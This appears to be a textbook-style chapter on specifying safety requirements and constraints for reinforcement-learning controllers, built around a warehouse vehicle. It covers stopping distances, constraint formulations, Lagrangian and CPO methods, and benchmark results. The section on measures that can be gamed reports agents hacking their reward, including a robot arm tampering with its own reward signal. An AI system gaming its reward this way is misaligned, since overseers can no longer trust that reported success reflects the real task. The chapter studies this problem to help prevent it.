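speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 m

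A vehicle driving at that speed toward someone 1 m away obeys the half-metre rule, but if it has no room to swerve, it will hit them whatever the policy does next. If it starts to react at 0.5 m, it travels 0.4 m before the brakes act and hits the person at about 1.9 m/s. The rule works only below about 1.1 m/s. The drone's fixed separation has the same flaw, because at the top permitted speed of 15 m/s the drone covers 0.25 m in less than 0.02 seconds.

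The required distance must therefore depend on speed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed such a rule at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, and published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), also assumes that the car behind may accelerate during its reaction time. If the warehouse vehicle could accelerate at 1 m/s² during those 0.2 seconds, it would need 1.63 m. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that no real vehicle could carry out a strategy that left out the response time.

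*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) summarises the model as letting a car at a safe distance accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits, and requiring a car that is too close to carry out a prescribed response. This suits a learned policy because training can find good behaviour in all the situations where the rule prescribes no response.

The 1.4 m distance applies to a person standing still. Someone walking toward the vehicle at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.8 m in the 1.2 seconds it takes to stop, for a total of 3.2 m. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the distance for a stationary person rises to 2.4 m. Calculating every state from which the vehicle can still avoid contact takes more work and is part of designing a shield.

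### Who has to meet the requirement

Imrie and colleagues distinguish the safety requirements allocated to an RL component from the versions of those requirements that engineers can build to. The two can look quite different for an image classifier, where "do not hit pedestrians" might become a maximum rate of missed detections. For RL they overlap because the policy's actions shape the behaviour of the whole system, and the more control the policy has, the more they overlap.

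Stopping within the clear distance depends on several parts of the warehouse vehicle. The brakes must keep providing a deceleration of at least 2 m/s². The scanner, computer and motors must together react within 0.2 seconds, including up to 0.1 seconds waiting for the policy's next decision. The policy must choose a speed low enough for the vehicle to stop in that distance. If an assessor tests only the policy, in a simulator with perfect brakes, a worn brake pad can still make the real vehicle violate the requirement even when the policy makes no mistake.

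### Requirements as formulas

"Always be able to stop" seems clear until two engineers write software to check it and get different answers. Temporal logic avoids this by adding a few symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "at some moment from now on". A number attached to F sets a deadline in seconds. With d for the clear distance ahead in metres and v for the speed in m/s, the stopping requirement is

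G (d ≥ 0.2v + v²/4)

In words: at every moment, the clear distance is at least the stopping distance. A vehicle that never leaves its charging station satisfies this formula perfectly, so the company needs a second one:

G ((on a mission and v = 0) → F≤60 (v > 0 or help called))

This means that whenever the vehicle stands still during a mission, it must move again or call for help within 60 seconds. A check on a single instant could not express this requirement, because whether standing still is acceptable depends on what the vehicle does in the next minute.

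Software can evaluate both formulas on a recorded mission and return true or false for each. The company decides separately how often a mission may fail, and can express that decision as a limit on expected cost or on probability.

### Why a reward is not a requirement

Putting safety into the reward instead of writing formulas can lead the agent to accept far too much risk. Suppose the vehicle receives +1 for each delivery and −10 for each collision, and that it keeps the +1 if it completes the delivery after a collision. With collision risk p, the average reward for attempting a delivery is 1 − 10p. This is positive for any risk below 10%, so the agent gets more reward by setting out than by staying put. At just under that risk and ten missions an hour, a vehicle would collide about once an hour. If those collisions were harmful contacts with people, the rate would be about a million times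 what the company tolerates.

The same arithmetic affects the choice between policies. A policy that makes 90 deliveries a day without a collision scores 90. One that makes 100 deliveries a day and averages 0.9 collisions scores 91, so training favours the second.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) turns this reasoning into a test. The test calculates the crash risk at which a reward function rates driving and staying parked equally, then compares that risk with what people would accept. It revealed problems in two published reward functions that had passed a simpler check. The test takes little effort and needs no training run, so there is little reason to leave it out.

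With a larger collision penalty, the agent needs more extra deliveries to offset a collision, but it can still offset one. A requirement sets a limit that applies however many deliveries the agent makes. The car industry's standards offer little help in turning hazards into requirements. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that neither ISO 26262, on faults in electronics, nor SOTIF, on hazards that arise without a fault, defines safety in a way that engineers could use as a reward. Many of the driving rewards it reviews simply subtract points for a collision. Under such a reward, a vehicle that passes very close to people at full speed scores as well as one that leaves them a metre, as long as it hits no one.

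### Hazards that nobody listed

Two warehouse vehicles could each stop correctly for the same packer and trap the packer between the shelves. An analysis of one vehicle at a time would miss this hazard, because neither vehicle would break a rule. Many analyses also neglect training. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers and lists only two that model the development process as well as operation. A badly chosen reward may be the root cause of a collision, but an analyst who studies only the finished vehicle is unlikely to find it.

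The best protection against unknown causes of a known hazard is to state the hazard broadly. "Moving too fast to stop within the clear distance" covers worn brakes, software faults and network behavior that no one has imagined. It doesn't cover a new hazard such as the trapped packer, which the company will probably learn of only through near-miss reports or tests with several vehicles. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbance tests may also miss rare cases.

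### Dangers the sensors cannot see

A laser scanner mounted at ankle height may miss a forklift's forks sticking out into the aisle at chest height. The policy then receives a clear distance of 10 m when the true distance is 1 m. A check of the stopping formula that uses the vehicle's own data would keep passing until the collision.

Thomas (2018) describes a well-known aviation case of this kind, the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993. The software inferred that the aircraft was on the ground from the speed of the wheels and the load on each main landing gear strut, which had to reach 6.3 tons. In a crosswind the aircraft touched down on one side first, and the wheels slid on the wet runway. The thrust reversers did not deploy for nine seconds, and two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons.

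The company should therefore state the requirement in terms of the real distance and set a separate requirement for how reliably the scanner must detect people and objects. It can also measure d to the nearest place that could hide a person, so a blind corner counts as an obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include caution in areas of limited visibility among their five basic rules. If no affordable sensor can detect raised forks, the company can change the ODD to ban raised forks from the vehicles' aisles.

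### Measures that can be gamed

Any measurable stand-in for what people want risks reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. Most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. The book's examples include a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without finishing its task, and a drone that earns points for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

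Experiments show how easily this can happen with machines. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated robot had a faulty sensor that gave it a large reward bonus for hard contact forces at high speed. TD3, a standard learning algorithm, ended up worse at the real task than a learner that never received the bonus. In a second experiment, a robot arm could tamper with its own reward by staying in a particular region. Random movement was very unlikely to reveal this, but TD3 consistently learned to do it once a target happened to lie in that region. A training run without reward hacking may therefore only mean that the agent hasn't found the opportunity yet.

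An agent can also exploit a loophole in the simulator. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a legged robot for research, reports a policy that earned a high reward in simulation with a movement the real robot could not reproduce.

The textbook recommends logging real task metrics separately from the reward. In the warehouse, the drop-off station could count arriving parcels and a ceiling camera could measure distances to people, and neither figure would be used in training. Requirements need the same scrutiny as the reward, because a policy trained to satisfy the 60-second formula could learn to creep forward one centimetre a minute. The company would then have to rewrite the formula in terms of progress toward the destination.

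### Requirements so strict that nothing moves

If the company assumes that anyone might run at the vehicle at 5 m/s, the vehicle needs 7.4 m of clearance to drive at full speed, which it would seldom have on a busy floor. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about motorways, where other cars can surround a car so that nothing it does guarantees safety. They write that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

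Their solution draws on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The vehicle plans for bad behaviour by others within reasonable limits, such as hard braking up to a stated rate, and ignores anything worse. Higher limits cover more real behaviour but make driving more timid, and the paper argues that regulators should set them.

This is a good way to make the trade-off visible, but it changes what the requirement covers. RSS is meant to ensure that a vehicle never causes an accident, whereas the company's tolerable rate includes every harmful contact, even when a person ran out from behind a shelf. The company therefore still has to estimate how often people's behavior falls outside its assumptions. It can also reduce the conflict by letting speed vary. At 0.5 m/s the vehicle stops in about 0.16 m, so it can keep moving near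 people if it moves slowly.

### Rules about causes and intentions

The law adds requirements of a different kind. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, sorts laws by what a learning agent would need in order to obey them. This is a position paper by a computer scientist, with no experiments, but the classification is useful.

| What the law restricts | Example | What checking it takes |
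|---|---|---|
| A state | Driving above 30 mph in town | The current state |
| Causing a state | A trading algorithm that creates a disorderly market | A model of cause and effect |
| A sequence of actions | Careless driving | A memory of past actions |
| Steps toward a future harm | Attempted crimes | A prediction of what would follow |
| Acting with an intention | Placing market orders in order to cancel them | A definition of intent |

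Most safe RL research deals with the first row. Temporal logic can also express sequences, and some versions can express probabilities and causes, but Ashton knew of none that could express intent. Even simple rules depend on context. Drivers normally may not cross a solid centre line to overtake, but they may be allowed to cross it to pass a stationary vehicle. Rules can also conflict. If a person stands in front of a vehicle that has stopped at a fire exit, the vehicle will break a rule whether it drives on or stays, so someone has to rank the rules in advance.

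Suppose the warehouse has a rule that vehicles must not force people to step aside. A packer who steps aside may be making room for the vehicle or going to lunch, and the scanner data look the same in both cases. The practical answer is to replace the rule with a stricter one about states, such as a limit of 0.5 m/s within 2 m of a person. The vehicle will sometimes slow down unnecessarily, but anyone can check whether it complied.

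Intent is harder to replace in this way. Ashton points to objective tests of whether an outcome was foreseeable from the action, which require only an outside estimate of the outcome's probability. These tests could work for recklessness and negligence. For offences that depend on what someone wanted, examining the people who chose the reward seems more sensible than examining the policy.

### Learning the rules from people

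Some rules are easier to demonstrate than to write down. Experienced forklift drivers know how much room to leave a colleague who is carrying a box, though few could give the distance in centimetres. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from people's behaviour a reward that would explain it. Ashton describes a 2018 project by Noothigattu and colleagues in which a program learned from demonstrations to play Pac-Man without eating the ghosts. A second component switched between the demonstrated behaviour and the program's own best play.

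Ashton gives two reasons for caution. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the program needs simplifying assumptions to choose one, and those assumptions may exclude the rule that matters. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz also noted in 2017 that the method does not infer rules that extend over time. It could learn a passing distance but would be poorly suited to learning "call for help after a minute". In the warehouse, if drivers never enter an aisle because nobody orders the goods stored there, the program may infer that the aisle is forbidden. If they all cut the same blind corner, it may infer that doing so is acceptable.

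People can also give feedback after training by reviewing what the policy does and correcting the objective. Senczyszyn and colleagues did this with their drone in 2026. After seeing it fly too close to trees, they added a penalty for coming within the minimum distance and planned extra training in progressively stronger wind. They have not published results for the retrained drone, so it is unknown whether the penalty fixed the problem or taught the drone to avoid trees by staying away from the delivery point.

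Ashton considers learning from demonstrations more suitable for unwritten customs than for regulated settings, where the rules already exist in writing. The warehouse company could likewise learn from its drivers how much room feels polite, and use that to make the vehicles easier to work beside. But the stopping distance follows from the brakes and the speed, so the company shouldn't let a demonstration override it, however skilled the driver.

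## Choosing the mathematical form of the constraint

The stopping formula shows whether a single recorded mission was acceptable. To train or judge a policy, the warehouse company also has to decide how to combine results from many missions. It could limit the average number of violations, the share of missions with a violation, or the worst outcome of any mission. Switching from one limit to another can reverse which of two policies is acceptable, so the choice concerns safety as well as mathematics.

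### One rate in three units

The company's tolerable rate is in vehicle-hours, but a training program works with missions and decisions. At 6 minutes each, a vehicle completes 10 missions an hour. At 10 decisions a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, or 3,600 per mission. One harmful contact per million vehicle-hours is therefore the same as

1 contact in 10,000,000 missions, or
1 contact in 36,000,000,000 decisions ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per decision,

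which is about 2.8 contacts in 100 billion decisions.

The conversion assumes that vehicles spend all their operating hours on missions. It also counts each contact once, however long it lasts. If a vehicle presses against someone for half a second, a program that adds 1 at every decision will record five violations. The company should add 1 only when a contact begins.

### Seven ways to write a limit

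The usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the agent receives a cost cₜ as well as a reward. The cost measures harm or danger, for example 1 when a contact begins and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average total cost stays within a limit d:

maximise over π: E[R₁ + … + R_T], subject to E[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

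Extra deliveries can offset a penalty inside the reward, but not a breach of this limit. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constraints as the standard way to write safety specifications for RL. They argue that a cost for hitting people should carry over from one task to the next, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. In the warehouse, the limit d has to follow from the tolerable rate.

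Researchers have limited quantities other than the average total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define most of the forms below. C is the total cost of one mission.

| Form | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost (CMDP) | E[C] ≤ d | The average total cost of a mission is at most d |
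| Chance of any violation | P(cₜ > 0 for some t) ≤ δ | At most a fraction δ of missions contain a violation |
| Limit at every step | E[cₜ] ≤ m for every t | At each moment of the mission, the average cost is at most m |
| Violation with probability zero | P(cₜ ≤ m for every t) = 1 | No mission ever goes over m |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | The worst fraction α of missions have a mean total cost of at most d |
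| Worst case over a set of models | E_M[C] ≤ d for every model M in the set | The average stays within d however the surroundings behave, as long as the set includes that behaviour |
| No worse than a baseline | E[C] ≤ E[C_baseline] | The average total cost is at most that of a chosen older policy |

In this version, the "limit at every step" still applies to an average over missions, so one vehicle in a thousand could speed past a blind corner at step 500 if the others were slow enough at that step. The stopping requirement contains the word "always", so it needs the version that must hold with probability 1. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a minimum distance as an example of such a limit. It describes these limits as much harder to learn than limits on a total, and notes that engineers often enforce them with a separate component such as a shield.

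A limit on the total can also hold with probability 1. Suppose a vehicle may spend at most 20 seconds per mission within 2 m of a person. It starts with a balance of 20, and each second near someone subtracts 1. The total stays within the limit exactly when the balance never falls below zero, so software can check the mission-wide limit at every step. *Saute RL* (2022) adds this balance to the state the policy observes, so the policy can learn to take more care as the balance runs down.

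The worst-case form is for conditions that the company cannot specify exactly. If a vehicle brakes well on 95 dry days and poorly on 5 damp ones, its average may be within the limit even though every damp day exceeds it. Including both the dry and the damp floor in the set of models rules this out, because the constraint must hold for every model in the set. Engineers often train a policy in many randomly varied simulators, a technique called domain randomisation. This helps, but it usually improves average performance across the simulators, so the worst one still needs a separate check.

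The baseline form resembles the railway principle that a new system should be no riskier than the old one. Some researchers apply it to reward and treat any drop as unsafe. Ray and colleagues object that this confuses performance with safety, since a new policy could deliver more parcels but also hit more people. The comparison should therefore use cost. The baseline should also stay fixed, because if each quarterly release may be 5% worse than the last, the risk could double in less than four years.

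### Two policies with the same average

Suppose policy A has a cost of 1 on every mission, perhaps because it always passes someone a little too closely. Policy B has a cost of 0 on 99% of missions and 100 on the remaining 1%.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of missions | 1 | 20 |
| Chance of any cost | 100% | 1% |
| Highest cost on one mission | 1 | 100 |

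The figure is 20 because one fifth of B's worst missions cost 100 and the rest cost nothing. Both policies satisfy a CMDP constraint with a limit of 1. Only A satisfies a CVaR limit of 5, and only B satisfies a 2% limit on the chance of any violation. Which policy is preferable depends on what the costs represent. Most people would choose A if 1 is a moment of unease and 100 is a broken leg, but B if 1 is a bruise and 100 is a long but harmless obstruction.

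Experiments also show that an average can hide bad outcomes. *Saute RL* reports the costs of several algorithms during training on a simulated task in which a car drives to a goal. An algorithm with no constraint had an average cost of about 20, and one episode in 100 had a cost above 68. PID Lagrangian, which enforces a limit on the average, lowered the average to about 14, but one episode in 100 then had a cost above 83. The paper's own method had an average cost of 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost. Its reward was about 5% lower than the unconstrained algorithm's.

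At the usual settings, CVaR adds nothing to a limit on average cost for rare disasters, even though it seems the natural choice for them. When violations happen on a smaller share of missions than α, CVaR is the average cost divided by α. For policy B that is 1 / 0.05 = 20. Harmful contacts should happen on only one mission in 10 million, so a limit on the worst 5% would be a limit on 20 times the average. It could not distinguish ten accidents with one injury each from one accident with ten injuries. Distinguishing them would require an α of around 1 in 10 million, and no ordinary training run includes enough missions to estimate CVaR at that level. CVaR suits frequent events, such as passing people too closely.

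### From an average to a probability

A limit on an average can guarantee a limit on a probability. A mission with at least one violation adds at least 1 to the count of violations, so

P(any violation in a mission) ≤ E[number of violations in a mission]

If the company keeps the expected number of contacts per mission below 1 in 10 million, the chance of a contact is also below 1 in 10 million. But a low chance of contact does not guarantee a low expected number. If B's cost is a count of violations, its chance of any violation is 1%, but its expected number is 1. A company that limited the expected number to 0.01 would reject B even though B meets a 1% limit on the chance of a violation.

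*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, builds this relation into the cost. For a mission of n steps and an allowed chance δ, an unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/n and a safe state has a cost of −δ/n. The average total cost per mission must be at most zero. For the warehouse, δ is 1 in 10 million and n is 3,600, so each safe decision lowers the total by 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹, the tolerable rate per decision. It takes 36 billion safe decisions to offset one unsafe decision.

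*Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) argues that CMDP methods often struggle to enforce a bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state, because they control only the average over whole trajectories. This is fair in practice, but the inequality suggests that the loose limits people set, and the difficulty of measuring strict ones, contribute more to the problem than the formula itself.

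### What discounting does to late collisions

The inequality holds only if every violation counts in full. Most RL algorithms instead use discounting, which multiplies a cost t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. This keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it makes learning more stable. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 1,000 counts as

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

of a collision at the start. In the warehouse, step 1,000 comes only 100 seconds into a 6-minute mission. A policy that hit someone on every single mission, but always after the first three minutes, would satisfy a discounted limit of 1 in 10 million.

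Real training is less absurd than this, because most programs learn from each step of a mission as if a new sum began there, so a late collision still affects the decisions just before it. But the company can't use a discounted limit as evidence about whole missions. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that the error in its conversion grows with discounting, and offers a correction that reduces the credit for safe states. For the warehouse at γ = 0.99, the correction would reduce the credit from 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to about 2 × 10⁻²⁵, too small for any training program to use. Since missions end, it is simpler to leave out discounting or to set γ at 0.99999, where a collision at the last decision still counts about 96% as much as one at the first.

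Discounting also makes published limits easy to misread. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a total budget d into a limit of d(1 − γ) per step. With a budget of 25 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.25 per step. Without discounting, the same budget over 1,000 steps averages 0.025 per step, which is ten times stricter.

### Lagrangian methods

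Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a penalty whose size changes during training. The program maximises

E[reward] − λ × (E[cost] − d)

and after each round of missions it adjusts the multiplier λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − d), but never below 0

Here η is a small step size. If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 40 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15 in that round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned penalty weight on violations, which rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and can fall once it is well below.

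With an explicit constraint, nobody has to guess the right penalty for unsafe behavior. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. The robot violated the constraint by a wide margin under a fixed penalty of 1, and never learned to earn any reward under a penalty of 5.

The drawback is that the penalty for violations adjusts late. If the warehouse policy discovers a faster but more dangerous way to take corners, the penalty is at first too low, and it rises only as violations accumulate. By the time the policy slows down, the penalty may be so high that the vehicles barely move, after which it falls again and the cycle repeats. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in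 control engineering, where a controller that reacts only to accumulated error tends to overshoot. Their PID Lagrangian method also reacts to the current error and its trend.

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, but reports results only from simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate multiplier for each state, which could weight the safety constraint more heavily at corners than in empty aisles. It finds that this makes the oscillation worse, and adds a penalty that takes effect immediately to counter it.

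### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant to keep every policy near the limit throughout training. In each round the program:

1. runs the current policy and records rewards and costs;
2. estimates how small changes to the policy would affect both;
3. picks the change with the largest predicted gain in reward, provided that the predicted cost is within d and the new policy stays close to the old one;
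4. checks the result against the recorded data, and takes a smaller step if the check fails.

The requirement to stay close to the old policy defines a trust region. Its size δ (here a distance between policies, not a probability) matters because the estimates are reliable only for small changes. If the policy already exceeds the cost limit and no change within the trust region would fix that, the algorithm takes a recovery step aimed only at lowering the cost. It also recalculates the multiplier each round instead of carrying over an old value.

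CPO comes with a proof that the cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε measures how much the new policy's actions could change expected future cost in the worst state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 140. But if the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the proven limit does not rule out any policy at these settings. Real programs also approximate the update, introducing errors that the proof does not cover.

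In the original experiments, CPO nevertheless stayed close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method sometimes far exceeded it. Larger tests reversed the ranking. Ray and colleagues, one of whom had led the work on CPO, were surprised to find that it did poorly against Lagrangian methods on their new benchmark. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, also found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. CPO and related methods kept their rewards high but were less safe, particularly on robots with many joints. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points to CPO's approximations, which can lead to bad updates.

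### What the benchmarks show

Most of this evidence comes from Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym benchmark and its successors. Simulated robots reach goals, push boxes or run, and incur costs when they enter hazard zones, touch pillars, knock over vases or break a speed limit. The usual limit is a cost of 25 per episode. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, the limit allows violations in 2.5% of steps. (*SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the scale of the costs varies by task.) A warehouse vehicle with the same allowance could spend 9 seconds of every mission in violation.

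That is about 900 million times the company's tolerable rate per decision. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because driving into a marked zone is closer to a near miss than to an injury. But it shows that the benchmarks measure how well an algorithm keeps a frequent event near a chosen average. They provide almost no evidence about events that should happen at most once in 10 million missions.

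In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest recent comparisons. They trained seven safe-RL methods, and one that ignores cost, on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. They repeated each 500-million-step run ten times. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25.

| Method | What it does with cost | Safe, out of 24 | Highest reward while safe |
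|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | Learns a price for cost | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Limits cost within a trust region | 20 | 6 |
| PPOPID | Learns a price, with PID control | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when the limit is broken | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 14 | 3 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts cost from reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
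| PPO | Ignores cost | 3 | 2 |

PPOLag was the safest method but seldom had the highest reward, while P3O, which had it most often, broke the limit on seven of the 24 tasks. PPOSauté uses the budget method from *Saute RL*, which is meant to keep the total cost within the limit with probability 1, but on most tasks it behaved much like the algorithm that ignores cost. Specifying a strict constraint therefore doesn't ensure that the trained policy will satisfy it.

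Policies also exceeded the limit during training, even when they ended within it. On a task in which a humanoid robot must run below a speed limit, this happened with every Lagrangian and penalty method that Tomilin and colleagues tracked. P3O's average overshoot on that task was larger than the whole budget. Overshoot happens partly because an agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

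Violations continue after training for several reasons. Reward pushes the policy up to the limit, so even a small error in the measured average cost can put the policy over it. The costs of single episodes also vary around the average. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a safe RL software library, plots episode costs on both sides of the limit. If the cost is still oscillating when engineers stop training, whether the frozen policy is safe depends partly on when they stop. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most of the algorithms it tested struggled to find a consistently safe policy because of oscillation near the limit.

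The obvious precaution is to train with a stricter limit than the requirement. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, it adapted to each. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. They did not test limits near zero, where the warehouse's requirement lies, and reward could fall even more steeply there.

### Three levels of safety

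*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods by how strictly they enforce safety constraints. Level I methods, which include those based on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), use soft constraints. These only encourage the system to comply, through a penalty or a limit on expected total cost. Level II methods use probabilistic constraints, which the system satisfies with at least a stated probability p. Level III methods use hard constraints, which the system satisfies at every moment.

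A Level II promise needs careful reading, because their formula applies p to each time step. A probability of 99.99% sounds high. But over a mission of 3,600 decisions, if violations are independent, the chance of getting through without one is

0.9999³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

so three missions in ten would contain a violation. To match the company's tolerable rate, p would have to fall short of 1 by only 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹.

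Brunke and colleagues stress that safety guarantees ultimately come from the assumptions in the problem description, so a Level III guarantee is only as reliable as those assumptions. For the warehouse vehicle, the assumptions include a dry floor and sound brakes.

Placing CMDPs at Level I is right for a limit of 25 per episode, but less clearly right for every CMDP. If the expected number of contacts is below 1 in 10 million, the probability of any contact is also below 1 in 10 million, which is a Level II statement. In practice, the levels differ in the evidence that the policy satisfies its constraint, so an assessor should ask for that evidence before giving credit for a constraint that looks strict.

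### Matching the form to the hazard

Wachi and colleagues recommend choosing the form according to how much safety the problem demands, and warn that constraints with probability 1 usually lower the reward. They add that methods for step-by-step limits typically aim for safety during training as well, while methods for total cost typically promise it only once training has converged. One system can mix the forms, and for the warehouse a reasonable allocation would be:

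| Hazard or harm | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving too fast to stop within the clear distance | Violation with probability zero, at every step | One violation can injure someone, and software can check the limit before each action |
| Harmful contact with a person | Chance of any violation, at most 1 in 10 million missions | This is the tolerable rate itself, and it includes people who behave unexpectedly |
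| Standing in an escape route | Total time within a budget, with probability 1 | A brief stop does little harm, and a long one cannot be offset by clear exits on other missions |
| Passing people too closely | CVaR | It happens often enough to measure, and an average would hide the worst passes |
| Brake wear and noise | Expected total cost | The harm adds up over many missions, so good ones do offset bad ones |
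| Damp floors and worn brakes | Worst case over a set of models | The company knows the range of conditions but not which one it will get |
| Unforeseen effects of a new version | No worse than a baseline | The old policy's record covers problems that nobody has listed |

A constraint should limit an average only if a good mission makes up for a bad one. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate limits on a total with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Limiting the car's average energy use across trips would be wrong, because a car that used half its battery on one trip and needed one and a half batteries for the next would comply on average and still be stranded.

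A limit on contact with people needs two of these forms together, because contact is too rare to train on directly. The 500 million steps of a CRAX run would amount to about 139,000 warehouse missions. At the tolerable rate, those missions would contain 0.014 contacts on average, so the program would almost always record no contacts and have nothing to learn from. The company can instead train on a more frequent warning sign, such as violations of the stopping rule. If one violation in 10,000 leads to contact, the limit becomes one violation per 1,000 missions, and a run of the same length would contain about 139 violations at that limit. The company would need separate evidence for the one-in-10,000 figure for each new policy, because training might remove the harmless violations first and leave the ones most likely to end in contact.

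## Setting requirements for the learning phase and for later changes

The constraints so far apply to a policy that has finished learning. A learning agent usually violates them many times during training, and the company will eventually want to replace the trained policy with a better one. The company therefore has to limit harm during training, in service, and when a new version takes over. These limits are easy to confuse, and meeting one does not ensure that the others are met.

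### Harm in training, in service and after an update

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that RL has traditionally judged only the policy that comes out at the end. An ordinary CMDP constraint does the same. Research on safe exploration, meaning learning without unacceptable harm along the way, asks for more. If πₙ is the policy in use during episode n, the requirement becomes

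E[C under πₙ] ≤ d for every n = 0, 1, 2, …

A vehicle that hits a shelf a hundred times in its first week and never again could satisfy the ordinary constraint, but it breaks this one. Conversely, a vehicle may learn without incident at walking pace in an empty hall and then be unsafe at full speed among people.

For training on the real floor, a limit on total harm makes more sense than a rate, because training ends. Suppose the company lets vehicles learn there for 500 vehicle-hours, and that their contact rate in that time is 100 times the tolerable one:

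500 hours × (100 contacts / 1,000,000 hours) = 0.05 contacts

That is a quarter of what the company accepts from the whole fleet in a year. Staff might agree to it for a one-off trial, but they should get to decide on it separately. An update needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with the old version, because a new policy can be better on average but worse at one corner.

Researchers often set the limit at a level that lets the algorithm learn. *SB-TRPO* reports that the cost of the violations required for learning to progress ranges from around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on others. It proposes a limit of zero, arguing that any higher limit builds in an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk. This objection is fair when someone picked the limit to make training work, but weaker when the company has derived it from a tolerable rate and defended it to its staff.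 A limit of zero in the formula also does not prevent the first accident during training on a real machine.

### Why zero violations needs prior knowledge

A vehicle that starts with no map, no model of its own motion and no list of dangers can discover that a state is harmful only by entering it and receiving a penalty. Before it tries a new action, its data are consistent both with the action being harmless and with the action injuring someone, and no calculation on those data can determine which is true. The vehicle can either repeat actions it has already tried and stop learning, or try new ones and risk causing harm. It might avoid harm by luck, but nobody can guarantee that beforehand.

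Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same point formally in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*: without prior knowledge the problem is generally ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how the system behaves. Certifying even the first action as safe requires some such assumption.

Many exploration algorithms come with guarantees that assume the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can eventually undo every mistake. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that this assumption fails in most physical systems, which would break before the agent had explored much. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, for example, can't take off again.

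A requirement of "no violations during training" is incomplete without a statement of the knowledge it relies on. The source of that knowledge determines which dangers it rules out.

### Simulators and the gap to reality

A simulator's equations contain the prior knowledge. Engineers call the difference between those equations and the real world the simulation-to-reality gap.

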